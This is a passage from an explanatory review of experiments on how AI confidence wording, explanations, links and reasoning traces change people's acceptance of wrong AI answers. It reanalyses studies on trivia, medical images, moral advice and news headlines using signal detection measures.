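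The researchers assigned the wording regardless of whether the answer was right. Hedging therefore made people more doubtful of AI answers in general, much as if they had raised their acceptance threshold, the standard an answer must meet before they accept it. A chatbot that began every reply with "I am not sure" might make people doubt both the false claim that Lima is west of Miami and the true claim that Lima is on the Pacific coast.

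The experiment did not directly measure how many wrong answers people accepted because of confident wording. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time, but that figure combines right and wrong answers across all the versions.

A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on doubtful answers. To estimate how much more, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For example, they kept a rating of a low-confidence answer only if the reader had seen "I am not sure". In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody had used a chatbot that hedged consistently. People who did might learn to take its hedges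 more seriously.

A UC Irvine news release (2025) about the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reports that such changes could help users "better distinguish fact from fiction". This fairly describes the ratings, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across the experiments, people using GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model, and people using PaLM 2 were right 45% of the time, compared with 47%. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

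A reader who doubts one of four options still doesn't know which of the others is right. If they give the AI's answer a 40% chance of being right and each of the other three a 20% chance, they should still choose the AI's answer. Hedging could help more with a yes-or-no question like the one about Lima, where anyone who thinks "yes" is probably wrong should answer "no". It could also prompt someone to look up the answer, which the participants who answered trivia questions were told not to do.

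### Confidence as a track record

"Confidence" can also mean how much testing an adviser has had. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the high-confidence condition, they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for the task, and in the low-confidence condition that testing and training were still under way. The advice only identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile, without confident prose or reasons.

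Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate with both, 11.7% and 11.4%. The overall rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice those in its text, so the absolute levels are uncertain.

In the full survey of 9,000 adults, people changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested, so it would be wrong to conclude that the public ignores information about testing. To match the cadets, the researchers compared them only with respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university. This smaller group was right only 52% of the time in the untimed practice rounds, against 77% for the cadets. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, so some of these people may have paid little attention to the task or to the description of the adviser.

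These rates combine right and wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also report that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the easier trials they analysed, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. But they do not break those cases down by how well tested the AI was, so the study does not show whether a reassuring description makes people accept more wrong advice.

### Cue deference, automation bias and persuasion

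Someone who believes a statement because it appears in dark blue, or because it begins with "I am sure", has not weighed any reason for it. This is cue deference, which means accepting a claim because of a surface sign. It counts as persuasion by the peripheral route in Petty and Cacioppo's broad sense, but not as persuasion in the narrower sense of finding the reasons good.

Expressed confidence is closer to automation bias than fluency is. The students who read about Osorno had no machine adviser to defer to, and a well-printed book should have the same effect on them. A person who believes an AI's "I am sure" is relying on the AI's report about itself, which is automation bias if it replaces checking the person would otherwise have done.

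If an AI's expressed confidence tracked its accuracy, people would be right to believe "I am sure" more readily than "I am not sure", just as the cadets were right to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. But in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the wording was unrelated to accuracy, and participants had no easy way to discover this.

The effect is harder to classify when reasons follow a cue such as "I am certain", because the cue may also bias how a reader judges those reasons, as the heuristic-systematic model allows. A single rating at the end cannot separate the wording's effect on belief from the argument's.

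## What adding an explanation does to the acceptance of wrong answers

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds by giving some people a wrong answer alone and others the same wrong answer with an explanation. An explanation here means text offered in support of an answer, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer.

In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge difficult claims, such as whether only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. When ChatGPT's explanation supported the wrong verdict, people who read it were right 35% of the time, against 49% for people who judged the claims without help. Each group had only 16 people. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so the wrong verdict alone might have caused most of the drop in accuracy, as the labels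 alone did for the radiologists.

### The same answer with and without reasons

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included the missing comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with responses from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

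To write the responses, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They then deleted the explanations to make the answer-only versions. Some responses also included three links to web pages. Participants could open these, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches. Each participant saw one response for every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether Theta was right.

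The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. Since there were only two options, anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
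| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points without links and by 8.7 points with them. The 4.6-point increase, taken alone, could be due to chance. The average increase is about 7 points, and a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that this is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the acceptance was there even without an explanation, but the 78.2% can't all be attributed to deference. No group answered the questions without Theta, and the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Many participants probably agreed with Theta's wrong answer because they already believed it, which would also explain why they accepted unexplained wrong answers more often than unexplained right ones.

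The explanations had a much larger effect on how people rated the responses. On a seven-point scale of how well a response justified its answer, wrong answers averaged 2.81 without an explanation and 5.51 with one. Right answers with an explanation averaged 5.52, so people found explained answers about equally well justified whether they were right or wrong. Explanations also made people less inclined to question wrong answers. When responses had no links, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after an unexplained wrong answer, but only 28% did after an explained one.

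### Links and contradictions

Links, unlike explanations, made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of that gap may exist because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. The linked pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot supplies. When an explanation accompanied the links, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

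Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation, counting responses both with and without links.

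The contradictions arose by accident, so the comparison is between different questions, and the three with contradictions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. But several participants described the Brazilian numbers in their comments, so at least some people read the explanation closely enough to use it as evidence against the answer. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation.

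### Separating discrimination from the acceptance threshold

An explanation can make people accept more answers by lowering their threshold for accepting an answer or by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second case, the extra answers they accept are mostly right. How often people accept wrong answers does not, on its own, show how much of each has happened.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that every answer strikes a reader as more or less plausible, and that the reader accepts any answer above a certain level of plausibility. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of right answers and that of wrong ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the level an answer has to reach, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share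 of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who cannot tell right from wrong at all has a d′ of 0. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no leaning towards accepting or rejecting would be right about 69% of the time. A negative c means that a person leans towards accepting.

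Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment that suits this calculation. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects but were unlikely to solve problems this hard. The AI's answer was right on four problems and wrong on four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

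The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by a model to argue that the answer was correct. A third saw the reasoning trace, the long working text the AI produced before answering, and a fourth saw a short summary of that trace. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

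The paper reports recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and precision was 53.3%. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people would therefore accept about 114, of which 61 would be right and 53 wrong. The z values for these two acceptance rates are 0.28 and 0.09, so d′ is 0.19.

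The table gives the results of the same calculation for each group.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

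Palod and colleagues also report acceptance of wrong answers directly. Those figures differ from these by up to about one percentage point, evidently because the counts differ slightly. In the direct figures, people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 54.2% with the answer alone, so the trace did not increase acceptance.

### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. "Persuasive" fits reasonably well, since both the one-sided explanation and the trace lowered the threshold for accepting an answer by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

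The second half does not fit the results. Discrimination (d′) was higher in all four groups that saw an explanation than in the group that saw only the answer, and it was highest with the trace. People with the trace and people with the two-sided explanation were both right 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people with the answer alone. If the two-sided explanation was informative, it is hard to see why the trace was not.

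The paper's own main measure, false trust, supports the same conclusion. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. A footnote attributes the high figure for the answer alone to participants not knowing enough to judge a bare answer. That seems right, but it implies that the explanations gave them useful information for judging answers.

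Both the two-sided explanation and the summary of the trace led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, according to the paper's direct figures. The summary's effects were smaller, but they contradict the paper's claim that only the two-sided explanation had both effects.

These differences are too uncertain to prove the opposite conclusion. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each of those percentages has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and probably more because each person made several of the judgements. Even the largest gap in d′ in the table, between the trace and the answer alone, would arise by chance about one time in seven. People accepted about 15 points more of the right answers when they saw a one-sided explanation or a trace. This is the best-supported difference, but it is only a little over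 two standard errors.

The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues gives firmer evidence about the threshold. By the same calculation, explanations lowered it by 0.25 without links and 0.24 with them, close to the shift for the one-sided explanation in the smaller study. The effect on discrimination was less consistent. When people saw an explanation, d′ rose from −0.33 to −0.17 without links but fell from 0.15 to 0.10 with them. (A negative d′ means that the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones, as one would expect from questions chosen to mislead people.) Explanations therefore seem to make people more willing to accept answers in general, but whether they help people tell right from wrong may depend on the task.

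One plausible reason is that participants who remember some school mathematics can check a few steps of a solution, and a wrong solution is more likely to have a step that looks odd. They can check much less in an explanation about the water content of lungs.

### Arguments on both sides

The two-sided explanation improved discrimination about as much as the trace did, but did not change the threshold. With the two-sided explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with the trace (47% vs. 55%) but rejected more right ones (32% vs. 24%). The two-sided version is therefore better only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

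The arguments against an answer could be weak. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the AI has correctly evaluated an integral, and the reasons for doubt are mostly mistakes that someone could have made but the AI did not, such as getting a sign wrong in one step. Someone who cannot do the integral might still become less sure of the correct answer.

Si and colleagues had found a similar trade-off. On claims for which the one-sided explanation was wrong, showing ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. On claims for which the one-sided explanation was right, it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Treating agreement with the one-sided verdict as acceptance, d′ was 0.74 with one-sided explanations and 0.76 with two-sided ones. In that experiment, arguing both sides seems to have made people harder to convince without making them any better at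 telling which verdicts were right. (Whether this makes two-sided explanations a useful remedy also depends on why people accept wrong answers in the first place.)

### Moles, melanomas and medical training

The largest of these experiments, on skin disease, compared members of the public with primary care physicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

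In the public experiment, 623 people without medical backgrounds looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An AI trained for the task was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation in words from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

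Overall, AI help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of help. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, any drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong equals the increase in how often people chose its wrong answer.

| Shown to the participant | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
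| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Most of the loss from a wrong prediction occurred even without an explanation, but an explanation in words added 6.5 points. Using a statistical model that adjusts for characteristics such as age and experience of skin disease, the researchers estimated the extra loss at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. So the effect is probably real, but it could be quite small.

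The explanation also added 4.8 points when the AI was right, and the AI was right five times out of six. Overall, people who read explanations in words therefore improved by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the prediction. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. That is a good argument for explanations when all errors are equally serious, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole is much worse than the reverse.

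The explanations often applied a real diagnostic criterion to an ambiguous case, and rarely described features that were not in the photograph. In one example, the AI mistook an irregular but non-cancerous mole for a melanoma and cited the mismatch between its two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a reader could look at the photograph, see that the halves were different and accept the wrong diagnosis, even though asymmetry alone does not establish melanoma.

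The physicians in the second experiment apparently did better. These 153 primary care physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, and the AI was correct about 79% of the time. According to the abstract, the physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations in words and by 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also reports that the explanations made physicians' confidence better match whether they were correct.

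Accounts of how well physicians resisted wrong advice vary. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The more cautious account is justified, because Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse when they saw a wrong AI suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

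Using accuracy to measure the physicians' resistance is also a problem because their task was so difficult that, without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy that low cannot fall by 21 points, however much the physicians defer. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have accepted a wrong answer, but their accuracy would not change. To show that physicians resist wrong explanations, researchers would have to count how often the physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

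The researchers warn that the public and physician experiments are not directly comparable, since one had two options and the other was open-ended. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same cases. But if the students' accuracy started about as low as the physicians', it could not fall far either.

Other evidence suggests that explanations can help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation added, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding melanomas and ruling them out. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists could have improved overall while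 accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

### Why acceptance rises

Comparing answers with and without explanations shows that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but it doesn't show why. An explanation makes the response longer, shows that the AI has reasons to give, and presents those reasons. Any of these could have convinced someone to accept the answer.

Some evidence suggests that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a cue to accept the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one participant felt that the missing explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". In the skin study, explanations in words had an advantage over heat maps and similar images when the AI was right, and this advantage was more noticeable when dermatologists had rated the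 explanations as poor.

Other results are difficult to explain unless people read the reasons. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even though an explanation was still present. And if people were responding only to the presence of a reasoning trace, the trace should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. In the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, it raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong ones by at most 2.

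If an AI argues equally well for right and wrong answers, as Theta's readers thought it did, someone who weighs every argument and believes the convincing ones will accept more of both. Careful and shallow reading would then produce the same figures, as with the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a lower threshold as a sign of deference or better discrimination as a sign of careful reading.

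## Whether the quality of the reasons matters

Researchers can test whether readers weigh an AI's reasons by giving some of them bad ones, as Petty and colleagues did in their exam experiment. If readers weigh an explanation, they should find a bad one less convincing than a good one. If the mere presence of an explanation works as a cue, they should find both equally convincing.

The test is more informative when it finds a difference. If good reasons convince more people than bad ones, at least some people must have taken in the content. If both work equally well, people may have ignored the reasons, but they may also have read them and missed the flaws in the bad ones, or been ready to agree whatever reason they were given.

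### Empty reasons at a photocopier

The best-known evidence that any reason will do comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which the researchers called "placebic". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

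The table shows how many people agreed.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. For a large favour, it worked no better than giving no reason, while the real reason seemed to help, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, until the favour takes some effort. This resembles the sufficiency threshold in the heuristic-systematic model, since someone with little to lose can agree without evaluating the reason.

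The result for small favours comes from a difference of five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalculated the experiment's uncertainty in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed when they heard no reason and 50% when they heard the empty one, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 points more for small favours than for large ones, but this estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 19. Gelman found that later writers, including Daniel Kahneman, had described the experiment as if almost any explanation worked on almost anyone.

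The small-favour groups also could hardly have shown that the quality of a reason matters. Since 93% of people accepted an empty reason, a better one could barely have raised the rate.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) repeated the procedure with different reasons. In one experiment with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when he or she claimed to feel really sick. Both requests had the same form, so people must have paid attention to the content. Two further experiments, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Folkes called the work a partial replication, and Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a fair defence of their paper, but it gives little support to the popular version.

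Letting someone use a photocopier is also different from believing them. A person might notice that "I have to make copies" isn't a real reason and still step aside, because five pages aren't worth arguing over.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. Eiband and colleagues report that the empty explanations may have produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Trust ratings also may not reliably predict what people will accept. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations changed how people rated wrong answers far more than how often they accepted them.

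### Whether people read explanations

Empty and real explanations would also have the same effect if people read neither. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found some evidence of this by accident. In their online study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants looked at each student's data, made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which data had influenced it, through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

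To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

This probably exaggerates how often people skip an explanation they need. The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and the researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. That fits Springer and Whittaker's suggestion that people examine a system's output mainly when it surprises them.

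Participants took roughly four times as long when the AI's suggestion came with a text explanation, so they evidently read at least some of the text. When the AI disagreed with them, participants who saw text explanations and had no experience of AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. For those with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The researchers did not test this contrast formally, but the inexperienced group seems to have found the text convincing whether or not the answer was right.

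Eye tracking can show where people look, but not how they interpret what they see. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded the gaze of 16 hospital staff as they considered six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. With explanations, the median share of looking time spent on the AI's advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Acceptance hardly changed. Staff accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without.

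Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, which would come close to automation bias. But some of the shift away from the plan is unavoidable, because extra text takes time to read. The sample of 16 people is also too small to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance.

### Moral advice without the argument

A much larger experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), tested how people respond to an AI's advice when it comes without an argument. Participants were asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Ethical theories differ on this case, and most people say no.

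Before answering, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022, soon after its release. Some saw one sentence of advice followed by several sentences of argument, and others saw only the advice. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". They analysed the 1,269 people who could identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards.

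The table shows the percentage who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser | Argument included? | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a large difference, with gaps of 43 to 59 points between the two columns. Adding an argument made no significant difference with either adviser. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the argument's effect on the gap was between a 16-point reduction and a 3-point increase, so the argument is unlikely to have made the advice much more influential.

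Krügel and colleagues argue that moral dilemmas are unpleasant, that any advice offers an easy way out, and that people justify their choice to themselves afterwards. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it was from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought it was from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), even though the wording was identical. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that people made up for the advisor's lack of authority by finding its advice more plausible.

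This last inference is shaky. The researchers doubt that people followed ChatGPT because its advice seemed plausible. They reason that this would mean random assignment had failed and put people who found the advice plausible into the ChatGPT groups. But the label could have changed how people judged the advice. Someone who expected nonsense from a chatbot might have been impressed by a sensible paragraph. The comparison also leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Removing the argument changed little, which is better evidence that it was unimportant.

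Even that evidence is hard to extend to other questions. The experiment compared an argument with no argument, rather than a good argument with a bad one. Advice to sacrifice one person to save five also implies its main reason already, and many people can think of the main objection themselves, so someone who read only the advice might have considered much the same reasons as someone who read the argument.

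The researchers chose this dilemma because advice about it had been unusually influential in their earlier work. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so following the advice doesn't count as overreliance. The abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, more tentatively suggests that advice "might" offer an easy escape from a moral dilemma.

### More persuasive wording

Another approach is to keep the answer the same and make the explanation more forceful. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people judge whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student passed a class. Participants saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter of them saw no explanation. The others saw one that the researchers had prompted the model to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers predicted that more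 persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more often and make them less accurate.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). How often people followed the AI did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. In follow-up comparisons, only the neutral explanation led people to follow the AI significantly more often than when they saw its prediction alone (p = 0.03). The evidence was weaker for the somewhat persuasive explanation (p just under 0.09), and reliance appeared to taper off with the extremely persuasive one. The results are therefore evidence that a plain explanation makes people follow an AI more, but not that persuasive wording adds to this effect.

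An exploratory analysis helps to explain why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, which suggests that the explanations lowered their threshold for accepting an answer, as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Marusich and colleagues mostly varied the style of the explanations. The extreme ones used exaggerated and manipulative language but concerned the same facts, which participants could already see in the table. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people can tell a strong reason from a weak one. Participants took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, which may also have put some of them off. If so, those people must have paid some attention to the text. However, participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right,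 so they could have discovered that forceful explanations were no more reliable than others.

### Deceptive explanations and bad logic

Explanations made more difference when people judged whether news headlines were true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older language model. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong verdict and honest if it supports a right one.

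Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it does not show that the deceptive arguments were better. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most first ratings leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations had more room to change them.

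A more useful comparison is between a wrong label alone and the same label with an explanation. By the paper's estimates, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. As in the skin and general-knowledge experiments, the bare answer accounted for most of the effect, but here the explanation added a good deal.

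Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity. They counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right, so a valid explanation could still be false. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones (p = 0.02). That is about as much as deceptive explanations had added, so an invalid explanation seems to have had little more effect than the label alone.

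This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any explanation will persuade people. The paper's own background section presents that idea, citing the photocopier experiment as showing that explanations sway people "regardless of their quality".

The result did not hold for true headlines. A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that it is false, so a less convincing one should leave belief higher. Belief was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower when the explanation was invalid, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical explanation to accept a false claim, but will doubt a true one on weaker grounds. That may be right, since even a poor objection can make someone hesitate.

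Both results are less certain than their p-values suggest. The researchers used 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so comparing valid with invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines. Their analysis treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 20.

### When a bad reason looks bad

In the Lima example, the reason about the coasts is invalid by Danry and colleagues' definition, but many readers would accept it. The argument that Lima has more inhabitants is also invalid, and it is obviously irrelevant. An AI might instead claim that Lima lies at 85° west and Miami at 80° west. That argument is valid, but the figure for Lima is false, and a reader would have to know or look up the city's longitude to notice. Someone who weighs reasons would reject the argument about population but might accept the other two.

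A bad reason can only test whether people weigh reasons if they can recognise the flaw from what they already know. They can recognise a self-contradiction this way, which may be why people accepted fewer wrong answers when Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. Some of the invalid explanations for false headlines probably had recognisable flaws too. People usually can't recognise an invented fact this way, so they may accept an explanation that depends on one even after reading every word.

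Prior knowledge therefore matters a lot, but people's own estimates of it are a poor guide. In the headline experiment, people who said they knew more about a false headline believed it more after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but people rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so the explanation may have made them feel informed.

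Explanations also seem to have more effect the more they add to what readers already know. They had no detectable effect in a moral dilemma whose main considerations were already plain, and a modest effect in the prediction tasks, where the relevant facts were already on the screen. GPT-3's explanations of headlines, which could include claims that were new to readers, changed beliefs considerably. This pattern suggests that people use the content of explanations, at least when it is new to them, but differences in the experiments' models, measures or participants could also have produced it.

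Stakes may matter as well. In the photocopier study, the empty reason seemed to lose its effect when the favour was larger. Participants in the online experiments on moral advice, predictions and headlines had little to lose by accepting a bad argument. People making a real decision about their health or money would probably read more closely, which should help them notice a contradiction or an irrelevant reason, but would not help them notice a factual error such as a false longitude.

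## Taking an AI's word compared with being convinced by its reasons

A reader can study every word of an AI's explanation and still take part of it on trust. For example, an AI might argue that Lima is west of Miami because it lies at 85° west. That figure is false, but a reader who doesn't look it up has only the AI's word for it.

Testimony is a statement that a person believes because someone else said it. Psychologists who study persuasion ask what makes people believe testimony, while philosophers ask when it is reasonable to believe it. Both questions apply to wrong AI answers, because people can reasonably trust a source that turns out to be wrong, as patients sometimes do with good doctors.

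### Believing a speaker and believing an argument

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a stranger on the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. A passer-by who understands it, but has never considered whether it is true, has good reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor and much less reason if the stranger is a nine-year-old child. The passer-by can judge the claim only by who is speaking. If the child added a short proof that the passer-by could follow, the child's age would hardly matter, because the passer-by would be relying on the proof rather than the speaker.

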